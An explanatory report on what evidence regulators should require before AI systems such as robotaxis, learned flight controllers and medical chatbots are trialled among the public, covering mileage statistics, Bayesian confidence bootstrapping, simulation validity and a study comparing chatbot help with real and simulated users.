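# Prior evidence requirements before AI systems may be tested with the public

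## What counts as prior evidence, and why is it hard to get?

A prior evidence requirement is what a developer must show before it tests a system on the public or moves such a test to a riskier stage. Regulators set such requirements for self-driving cars, new medicines, medical devices, drones and some AI software. Some ask for a number of miles or flight hours, others for test results or a written argument that the system is safe, and many ask for a mixture. In every field, the regulator has to decide while the most useful facts about the system are still missing.

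On 24 November 2026 the self-driving software company Nuro, with its partners Uber and the carmaker Lucid, announced that it had begun running test cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area. Until then each car had carried a safety driver, a trained person who watches the automated system and takes over when needed. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 cars had driven that way in San Francisco and Houston. Faisal (2026) reports in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* that Nuro had also simulated driving on a large scale and run the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it rehearsed pedestrian encounters and right-of-way violations. Uber and Nuro plan to carry employees next and the public in early 2027.

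A regulator deciding whether Nuro could test its cars in Palo Alto with nobody aboard could ask how far the cars had driven, what had gone wrong along the way, how they had performed in Las Vegas, and why the company believed they were ready. The answers would be relevant, but they would be only indirect evidence of how the cars would behave on Palo Alto's streets without someone aboard to catch their mistakes, because the cars had never driven there alone.

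### What makes something a real-world trial

A real-world trial is the use of a system among members of the public, before its general authorisation or sale, to learn how it performs. Laboratory testing does not put the public at risk, since a closed course endangers at most the developer's own staff and a simulation endangers nobody. After general release, the developer's main purpose is to sell a service, and it learns from that service only as a by-product.

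By this definition, Nuro's trial began in December 2025, when its supervised cars first shared the road with pedestrians and other drivers. Removing the safety driver eleven months later started a riskier stage of the same trial.

Developers keep learning about a system after release, which can muddle arguments about what they knew beforehand. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, approves a new version of its system. They distinguish between prospective evidence, which a company gathers from simulation, closed courses and road tests before deployment, and retrospective evidence, which comes from monitoring the deployed cars and should confirm what the prospective evidence predicted. They complain that people often confuse the two. A regulator ruling on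 the next stage has only the prospective evidence for that stage.

### Four kinds of evidence

The most familiar kind of prior evidence is exposure, meaning the amount of operation in which harm could have occurred. Developers count it in miles, hours, flights, patients or conversations. Waymo's 2018 application to test without drivers in California, *Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program*, cited 5 million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. A regulator can use such a total to estimate how often common mishaps such as minor scrapes happen, but rare harms are much harder to estimate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses a figure of about one death per 100 million miles for American drivers. At that rate, ordinary human drivers would usually cover 5 million miles without a death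 too.

Tests away from the public make up for some of this. On a closed course or in a simulator, a developer can send a dummy child into the road a thousand times without waiting for a similar event in traffic. A chatbot's developer can test it on thousands of prepared questions overnight. But these tests include only the situations their designers thought of, and simulated pedestrians walk the way programmers expected. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulation, closed courses and public roads as all necessary, but says public roads provide some of the most direct measures of performance.

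Incident history covers crashes, near misses and complaints, along with what the developer did about them. It is useful because it is specific. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". Robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had been testing on public roads since 2009, but nobody could have learned from its total mileage that its cars had a weakness around roadworks. However, incident history covers only failures that have already happened and that somebody recorded. A new system has hardly any, and a regulator cannot tell whether that is because the system is safe or because it has had little use.

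A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Building a credible case for safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe it as a formal way for a company to explain how it decided that a vehicle can go without a human driver. A safety case usually includes the other kinds of evidence. It can also address dangers that have never occurred, which an operating record cannot. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues describe the twelve criteria in Waymo's approval process, which include cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, improper stops in traffic and conduct around pedestrians and cyclists. They argue that no single method covers everything that matters. Their paper leaves out the numerical targets, so an outsider who reads it learns what Waymo checks but not what result would count as a failure. Some of the targets appear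 in other Waymo publications.

A careful argument can still be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make this point with the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, both of which had passed costly assessments in advance. Their 2022 paper gives the older examples of early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Engineers had developed and verified both at great expense.

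### The circularity

The best evidence of whether a system is safe among the public comes from using it among the public, but the developer may not do that until it has shown that the system is safe enough. Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2022 that much of the uncertainty about the safety of self-driving cars is resolved only once the cars are in operation.

Civil aviation faced a similar problem decades ago. The rules for airliners in effect limit the chance of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, and no manufacturer could fly a new aircraft long enough before certification to demonstrate that. For software, Western regulators therefore ask the manufacturer to show that it followed good development practice, rather than to demonstrate reliability statistically.

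That route is much less open to AI because it relies on mature methods for checking conventional software against specific requirements. Machine learning undermines those methods because engineers train the system's key functions from data instead of writing them out. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that machine learning makes evidence from operation even more important. AI developers are therefore the least able to rely on a well-documented design process and the most in need of data from real roads or patients. They need public testing to get the evidence required before public testing, and this problem is harder for them than it was for the makers of autopilots.

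### Going in stages

The usual solution is to accept weaker evidence for tests that carry less risk. In a staged trial, each stage exposes few people or keeps a human in charge, and good results at one stage allow the next to begin. Nuro moved from testing supervised cars to testing empty ones, and plans to carry employees and then customers. Its permit for driverless tests also limited the cars to two counties and 45 miles per hour, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. A hospital can start with even less risk by using a silent trial, in which a diagnostic program runs on live cases and staff record its outputs without showing them to anyone treating the patient.

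Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast such a trial can safely grow. They call the process "confidence bootstrapping". The decision maker starts with a prior confidence, a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The system then runs for some amount of operation, *T*(past), without a mishap. From these two inputs the method finds how much further it can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level:

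*T*(future) = *k* × *T*(past)

The multiplier *k* depends on the prior confidence and on the accepted risk. The calculation assumes the worst about everything the decision maker has not specified. In effect, it allows for a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and common enough to show itself soon. For a decision maker who wants to be 95% confident of no mishap, the results look like this:

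| Further operation, as a multiple of the clean record so far | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Someone who only half believes in the system can justify running it a little longer. To justify running it for a hundred times as long as the record, they would need to have been about 95% sure of it before the trial started, in which case the record has added almost nothing.

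The paper also works through a small road test. Suppose the decision maker is 80% confident that a car will have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is nearly faultless over a short test, and will accept a 10% chance of a mishap. Then *k* is 3. One car drives for a month without trouble, which justifies three cars in the second month and nine in the third. By then the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months without trouble and can run for another 39, which will take nine cars a little over four months.

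This improves on guessing but does not remove the circular problem. Before the first road test, the initial 80% can come only from simulation, closed courses and experience with similar systems. How long a clean year's evidence lasts also depends on how fast the fleet expands. With *k* at 5, a clean year covers the next five years for a fleet of fixed size, but only about a year and a half for one that grows steadily from nothing, because more cars use up the allowance faster.

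The harder problem in practice is that the formula assumes the cars will keep driving in the same way and in the same kinds of place, while each new stage is meant to change something. Removing the safety driver changes a great deal, because during supervised miles the driver may have prevented the very crashes that the regulator wants to count. Developers can partly correct for this by simulating how an event might have ended without the driver's intervention, though the correction is only as accurate as the simulator. Waymo's predicted collision rate, for instance, combines observed collisions with simulated ones.

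### People who never agreed to take part

Nuro's stages control who sits inside the car but do much less for people outside it. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial and a passenger can decline a ride, but a cyclist in Mountain View has no practical way to avoid encountering a driverless car, and no company could get signed consent from everyone who might cross its path.

In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Certified Control* (2021) cites this accident, among others, as a reason to doubt the safety of automated cars.

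When volunteers bear the risk of a trial, their informed consent helps justify the trial. Bystanders have not consented, so the regulator in effect consents on their behalf and can rely only on the prior evidence. That seems a good reason to ask for more evidence when a trial endangers bystanders than when it puts only volunteers at the same risk.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

Under a fixed threshold, the rules set a minimum and anyone who meets it may proceed. For example, California's 2026 rules for automated cars require 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Applicants know what is required, and an official can check the figure without being an engineer. However, choosing a meaningful number is difficult. Waymo (2025) wrote that the industry had no consensus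 on how a company should demonstrate readiness, and its researchers want industry and regulators to settle what to measure before agreeing on minimum scores.

Some regulators have officials weigh the whole file and decide case by case. According to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a company that wants to test automated vehicles in Sweden must demonstrate an acceptable level of safety, but proposes its own criteria for what is sufficient. Case-by-case judgement suits systems too new for anyone to have set a sensible threshold. It also requires reviewers who understand the system nearly as well as its makers, and a company they turn down may struggle to find out what would have satisfied them.

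With self-certification, the developer declares that it has met the standard and the regulator accepts the declaration. The California form that Waymo completed in 2018 worked largely this way. Waymo affirmed that it had tested its cars under controlled conditions resembling their operational design domain (the roads, places, speeds, weather and times an automated system is designed for) and had "reasonably determined" that they were safe to operate there. The form required proof of $5 million in insurance, notice to local authorities and an outline of the training for remote operators. It set no minimum mileage and required no test results, so Waymo reported its 5 million miles voluntarily. Self-certification is quick and cheap, but it lets the developer, which has the most to gain from approval, decide whether it has met the standard.

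Regulators can combine these methods. California's 2026 rules require a safety case on top of the miles.

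## How much does a clean operating record prove?

Suppose a developer's car has driven the 50,000 test miles that California requires without hurting anyone. That is good news, but a fairly dangerous car could have done the same by luck. Simple statistics can put an upper limit on how dangerous the car might still be, but for rare harms that limit is discouragingly high.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the car injures somebody in a given mile. Assume that *p* is the same for every mile and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The car then has a probability of 1 − *p* of driving one mile without injuring anybody, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of driving *n* miles without injuring anybody.

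A car that injured someone once every 50,000 miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing 50,000 miles cleanly, so the record cannot rule that car out. By convention, statisticians rule out only those rates at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

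*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. A regulator would use 2.3 for 90% confidence or 4.6 for 99%.

| Clean record | Highest rate of harm still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50,000 miles | one event per 16,700 miles |
| 500,000 miles | one event per 167,000 miles |
| 100 patients | 3% of patients |
| 500 patients | 0.6% of patients |

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence means a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the limit. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, but how likely the car is to be safe also depends on what else the assessor knows.

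Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one per 265,000 miles. At that rate, an ordinary driver has an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with five times that crash rate has a 39% chance, so it would often pass a test that required 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with twenty times the rate has about a 2% chance and would usually fail.

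A drug that killed one patient in fifty would have a 13% chance of getting through a 100-patient trial without a death. Doctors might accept that risk in a drug for an otherwise fatal cancer, but not in one for headaches.

All these figures also hold only if every mile carries the same risk. Fifty thousand miles around one quiet suburb are little evidence of how safely a car will drive in a city centre at night. If a safety driver was aboard, the limit applies only to the car and driver together.

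### Deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. US road crashes were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

That distance is about 5,500 times California's 50,000 miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it, and in 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

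A record of 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they kill people 20% less often would take about 5 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues' account of the RAND calculation. Even a very good fleet would kill some people over that distance, so the assessor would be comparing two fairly similar death rates.

The American death rate has since risen. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a figure of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. That lowers the requirement to 250 million miles, because a higher human death rate is easier to match.

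By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated ten years earlier, when it seemed out of reach. Waymo still publishes no separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference, meaning one unlikely to be due to chance. Kalra and Paddock's figure is a minimum that applies only if nobody dies during those miles. It also uses a national death rate, while Waymo's miles come from a handful of cities.

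### Commoner harms

Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. The table below uses Waymo's figures for human drivers and its own cars, except for the human death rate, which is the 2013 national rate. The third column divides 3 by the human rate to give the distance cars would have to drive without an event of that kind to rule out a rate worse than the human one.

| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Waymo's rate per million miles |
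|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
| Crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | not published |

Even for injuries, the most common harm here, neither 50,000 nor 500,000 clean miles would be enough, though a million might be. Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* that Waymo's first million driverless miles, in parts of California and Arizona, produced no reported injuries. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with any rate up to 3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo now puts the human rate at 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the record was enough to show a lower rate than that of human drivers in San Francisco, but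 not in Phoenix.

The record was clean only for injuries. Those million miles also included two collisions of the kind that police record and that require at least one vehicle to be towed.

Waymo's cars later injured people, so its researchers could estimate a rate instead of an upper limit. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles. That is about three crashes, far too few to estimate the rate precisely. The current figure of 0.67 is based on about 180 crashes. The increase does not show that the cars got worse, because chance could easily produce three crashes where the current rate would give about five, and Waymo has also moved into new cities.

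Waymo's latest results are the strongest operating record that any self-driving company has published. Loupia (2026) covered them in September 2026 in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 841, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it has published the mileage and the list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculation.

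An outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has done a similar analysis with older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, since companies must report minor scrapes that most drivers would not. They found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. The whole comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes, so the city figures could easily change.

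Injury rates for driverless and human-driven cars are hard to compare because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 14% of those with an empty car caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with an occupied one. The figure for human-driven vehicles was 66%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

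Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%. This is a good reason to doubt that empty seats explain the whole difference. A regulator should still expect more injuries per crash from a fleet that usually carries passengers.

Even this much driving leaves gaps when it is divided by crash type or road type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks (2025)* sorted the crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven types. In the newest data, Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had about thirteen, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still limited, so the 271 million miles on city streets are little help in deciding whether its cars should drive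 on freeways.

Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous analysis.

A new applicant could gather evidence sooner by counting events that are more common than injuries. Zhao and colleagues studied disengagements, the switches from automated to human driving during tests. Waymo had recorded 528 of them in 51 months, enough to estimate that the next would come after about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. But Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a falling rate of disengagements as proof of safety, because as a car improves, its safety driver may trust it more, pay less attention and miss times when they should have stepped in.

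### What the assessor already knew

The rule of three assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage, but assessors know more than that. One of the researchers who developed the method below argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that gave some confidence in it beforehand. The useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

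Bayesian statistics is the standard way to judge how much a clean operating record proves. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible crash rates, and updates it as test miles accumulate. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and hardly anyone can defend that much detail. The detail can decide the result when there have been no crashes, though it would hardly matter if there were data from thousands of them.

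In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". Of all the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

Zhao and colleagues worked through an example with the same target as Kalra and Paddock, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is at least 100 times safer than that. For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior has two parts. It puts the 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer than the target, the worst that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% on a car only just worse than the target, because such a car fails the target but is the hardest to catch by driving it. After *n* miles without a death, confidence that the car meets the target is

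θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is the death rate that the designers aimed for and *p* is the target rate.

A confidence of 90% that the car is good means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. The good car would almost certainly complete the distance without a death, so the assessor needs enough miles that the bad car would have had slightly less than an even chance of doing the same. That distance is 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

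A sceptical assessor needs far more miles than Kalra and Paddock asked for. With prior confidence of only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must rise by a factor of 171 to reach 95% confidence. That takes 476 million miles.

At the other extreme, someone who was 95% confident at the start would need no miles, so the required mileage depends heavily on the prior. A short record hardly changes that starting confidence. By the same formula, 50,000 clean miles would raise confidence that the car meets the target from 90% to about 90.005%.

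The required mileage also depends on the size of the safety margin. If the assessor were 90% confident that the car was only twice as safe as the target, the requirement would be about 137 million miles, because such a car is harder to distinguish from one that narrowly fails. No amount of clean driving can justify a claim that the car is safer than its design goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

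Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car when something is in the way. Such a system could work without machine learning and be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. But they concede that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels that people want from self-driving cars.

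The method is more immediately useful when the reliability target is less demanding. For example, a robot that inspects offshore rigs might be allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 miles. If the assessor is already 90% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough. The rule of three would require about 3,000. An operator could cover either distance in an ordinary test programme.

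### Letting a trial grow on its own record

Bishop and colleagues apply the same conservative approach to a narrower question. A regulator approving the next three months of a trial can ask how likely a mishap is during that period, without having to establish the car's lifetime death rate.

Confidence bootstrapping, their method for growing a trial in stages, answers that. Let *P* be the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault, and let *u* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the record so far without a mishap. The chance of a mishap during further operation *k* times as long as that record is then

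(1 − *P*) × *u* × (1 − *u*ᵏ) / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *u*]

Since nobody knows *u*, the method uses whichever value makes the answer worst.

If the prior confidence that a system has no fault is 90%, and its trial is about to run for five times as long as it has so far, the worst value of *u*, the chance that a faulty system would have had no mishap yet, is about 0.69. At that value, the clean record lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 7%, and a faulty system would have an 84% chance of a mishap during the next stretch. The overall chance of a mishap is therefore about 6%, which leaves 94% confidence that there will be none.

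Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for how much more a system may operate at an accepted level of risk. The horizon extends as the system's clean record grows, so a trial that keeps going well can be allowed to continue.

A growing fleet shortens the horizon in calendar time. In one of their examples, five vehicles built for restricted places such as mines or factories run for two years without a mishap, which makes 120 vehicle-months. With *k* at 5, that record supports another 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but if the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, it will last only about ten months.

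The operator can soften the drop by adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that. The horizon then never falls below about fifteen months. For a fleet that has grown at a steady rate from the beginning, total operation rises with the square of time, and a clean record lasting *t* months covers the next

(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*

months. With *k* at 3, that means a clean year covers exactly one more year. The regulator can therefore limit the risk by controlling how fast the fleet grows, without asking for any new kind of test.

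Bishop and colleagues say that all of this holds only while neither the vehicle nor its use changes for the worse. Summer miles without a mishap do not justify a winter trial, and one test car cannot sample every region where a later fleet will operate. The method also applies only until the first mishap. After that, the simple model gives no confidence at all, and the assessor needs a different calculation.

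These conditions suit the mine much better than the public road. A truck that follows a fixed route could have an emergency braking system simple enough to be free of faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that an ordinary self-driving car has no dangerous faults, because traffic is complex and the car relies on machine learning. For such cars, they treat a very low accident rate as zero. In their road-test example, this works for about the first million kilometres, after which the small risk starts to matter.

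### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has written widely on self-driving cars, argues in *SCSC Talk (2022)* that bootstrapping from test exposure alone puts road users at undue risk. He says the same of "probably perfect" bootstrapping, which relies on the system probably having no faults, and of phased releases of new software.

Suppose a developer is sincerely confident in a car that in fact injures someone once every 100,000 miles. The car has a 90% chance of completing its first 10,000 miles without an injury. With *k* at 5, that record justifies another 50,000 miles, which the car has a 61% chance of completing without an injury. If it does, the regulator can allow 300,000 more, and the chance of completing those without an injury is 5%. The process does reveal the fault, but usually because the car injures somebody, and more often than not the car has passed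 two reviews by then.

The accepted risk also adds up across approvals. A regulator that tolerated a 5% chance of a mishap at each approval could, in the worst case, expect about one mishap for every twenty approvals. Passengers might agree to that risk, but pedestrians would be exposed to it without being asked.

Koopman is right to reject bootstrapping from exposure alone, and the mathematics of Bishop and colleagues supports him. They say their method does not create evidence from nothing. In their model, an assessor with no prior confidence can justify no further operation, however long the clean record. An assessor with 7% prior confidence who wants to be 95% sure of avoiding a mishap can extend the record by only 4%.

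The disagreement over "probably perfect" systems is harder to settle because it depends on whether anyone can justify the prior confidence. The formula protects against wishful thinking about how common a hidden fault might be, but not against an assessor who puts *P* at 90% when the evidence supports 50%. That is a serious weakness for a machine-learned car in city traffic, and the developer has every reason to choose the higher figure.

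Koopman would bootstrap on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. Bishop and colleagues describe related work in which he and his co-authors use warning signs as well as accidents to judge and improve a system's safety. For example, if the safety case predicted that the car would always give cyclists a metre of room, a pass at half a metre would count against the safety case, and the trial could stop before anyone was hurt.

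Bishop and colleagues allow something similar. They let the user of the method decide what counts as a mishap, and say that for safety the user would usually want to include events that could have caused an accident. A trial run on those terms would stop after a near miss. But near misses are common, so a clean record is much harder to keep, and someone has to recognise and record near misses reliably.

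Regulators can use the formula to test an applicant's request, whichever approach they prefer. A company that has driven 50,000 clean miles and wants to drive 5 million more is asking to drive a hundred times as far as it has so far, so nearly all of its confidence has to come from evidence it had before it started driving.

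## What can tests away from the public show?

A developer's evidence before a trial usually comes from tests away from the public, such as simulated traffic for a car or exam questions for a medical chatbot. Drug makers use animal studies for the same purpose. Each test uses a substitute for the public, so how much it proves depends on how closely the substitute behaves like real people on streets or in clinics.

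### Question sets

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. The developer counts how many the system gets right. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, takes its questions from licensing exams for doctors, where the pass mark is about 60%. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now get nearly everything right on such exams. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes several studies in which models matched or outperformed physicians on fixed clinical cases.

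A model's score on a medical exam carries over to patients only if they ask similar questions and supply the same facts. An exam question lists the relevant symptoms in a sensible order, but a worried person at home may not think to mention a stiff neck. The person also has to understand the answer and act on it, which no exam measures. The score means little if the answers were in the model's training data.

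### Simulation

In a simulated road test, the real driving software controls a virtual car. Engineers supply models of the road, the weather, the other road users, the sensors and the car's brakes and tyres. They then count collisions and near misses, or measure how much room the car leaves.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from real ones. A simulator that is easier than real driving gives false confidence, because the car passes tests that it would fail in traffic. Flaws in a simulator can also cause failures that would never happen on the road, and engineers waste time on them. The review cites cases where different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and others where only some of the failures found in simulation happened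 again on a physical vehicle.

Engineers check a simulator by rebuilding a recorded drive in it, with the same road and traffic, and running the same software. They then check whether the software detects the same objects, whether the virtual car brakes and turns like the real one, and whether the run ends the same way. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) mentions one such comparison, in which researchers made virtual copies of real driving footage and measured how well software tracked moving objects in both. How close the match has to be depends on the task. A simulator that is good enough to test lane-keeping on a dry motorway may be useless for testing whether a car can detect cyclists in the rain.

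The comparison is only convincing if it uses drives that did not go into building the simulator. A simulator adjusted until it reproduces a hundred recorded drives may still fail to reproduce others. The comparison should also cover more than one aspect of driving, because realistic images do not guarantee that a car would get the same test result in the simulator as on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

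Recorded drives also contain very few crashes, so engineers have the least data for checking a simulator in the situations where they most need it. A regulator could partly address this by asking the developer to predict from simulation how a set of emergencies staged on a closed course will turn out, and then watching the tests.

### A good score from a hundred runs

Even a perfect simulator can mislead if the developer runs too few tests. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) tests twelve versions of a program that learned by trial and error to land a simulated aircraft. Each version had to land safely at least 95% of the time, from varying starting positions and with random disturbances. A landing counted as safe if it stayed within limits on position, speed and pitch. No version got more than 100 test landings.

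One version landed safely 95.7% of the time, which would meet a simple 95% pass mark. But Jiang and Yang calculated only a 57% probability that its true success rate was at least 95%.

Their calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* safe landings and *f* unsafe ones, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1. The part of that distribution above 95% is the probability that the controller meets the requirement. For 100 landings, the formula gives:

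| Safe landings out of 100 | Probability that the true rate is at least 95% |
|---|---|
| 94 | 24% |
| 95 | 39% |
| 96 | 57% |
| 97 | 75% |
| 98 | 89% |
| 99 | 96% |

Jiang and Yang approve a controller only when this probability reaches 95%, so 98 safe landings out of 100 are too few. One of the twelve versions landed safely 99 times.

A controller that lands safely 96% of the time would need about 1,300 runs to be approved, because it is hard to distinguish from one that succeeds 95% of the time. That many runs cost little in a simulator but a great deal with real aircraft. A 95% success rate is also a very low standard for aircraft carrying people. By the rule of three, showing a success rate of at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 landings without a failure.

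More runs do not help if the simulated conditions are wrong. The probabilities apply only to the mix of disturbances and starting positions that the testers chose, so a controller could pass every run and still crash in a kind of gust they had not included. Jiang and Yang also used a simplified two-dimensional simulator.

### Closed courses

Closed-course tests use the real car, with its own sensors and brakes, and stand-ins for other road users. Staff might pull a dummy out from behind a parked van and record whether the car stops and how much room it leaves. The result carries over to the street if the dummy looks like a person to the car's cameras and radar, and if the tested situations are the ones that cause trouble in traffic.

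Test tracks can also simulate rain with sprinklers, but these may affect a car's sensors differently from real rain of the same nominal intensity. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* argues that engineers must check simulated conditions against real-world data before relying on them, even when the conditions are controlled and repeatable.

Some tests combine a real car with virtual traffic, so engineers can try a dangerous manoeuvre without putting anyone at risk. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that making more of a test physical does not necessarily make it stronger. If a real car brakes for a virtual pedestrian, the test provides good evidence about its brakes but no evidence that it would notice a real pedestrian.

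Tests on closed courses are slow, so they produce few trials. A car that stops for a dummy 60 times in a row could still fail to stop one time in twenty on average.

### Simulated users and real ones

Whether a medical chatbot helps people depends on what they type and what they do with the reply. Developers can test this without people by instructing a second language model to play the patient. They give the model a description of an illness, have it exchange messages with the chatbot, and record what it decides to do. The result applies to real patients only if the simulated patient is about as vague, forgetful and stubborn as they are.

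Bean and colleagues, in a study led from Oxford, checked this with real people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having those symptoms. Some got help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), assigned at random. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

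| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

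The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of which were right, and people were bad at picking the right one. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

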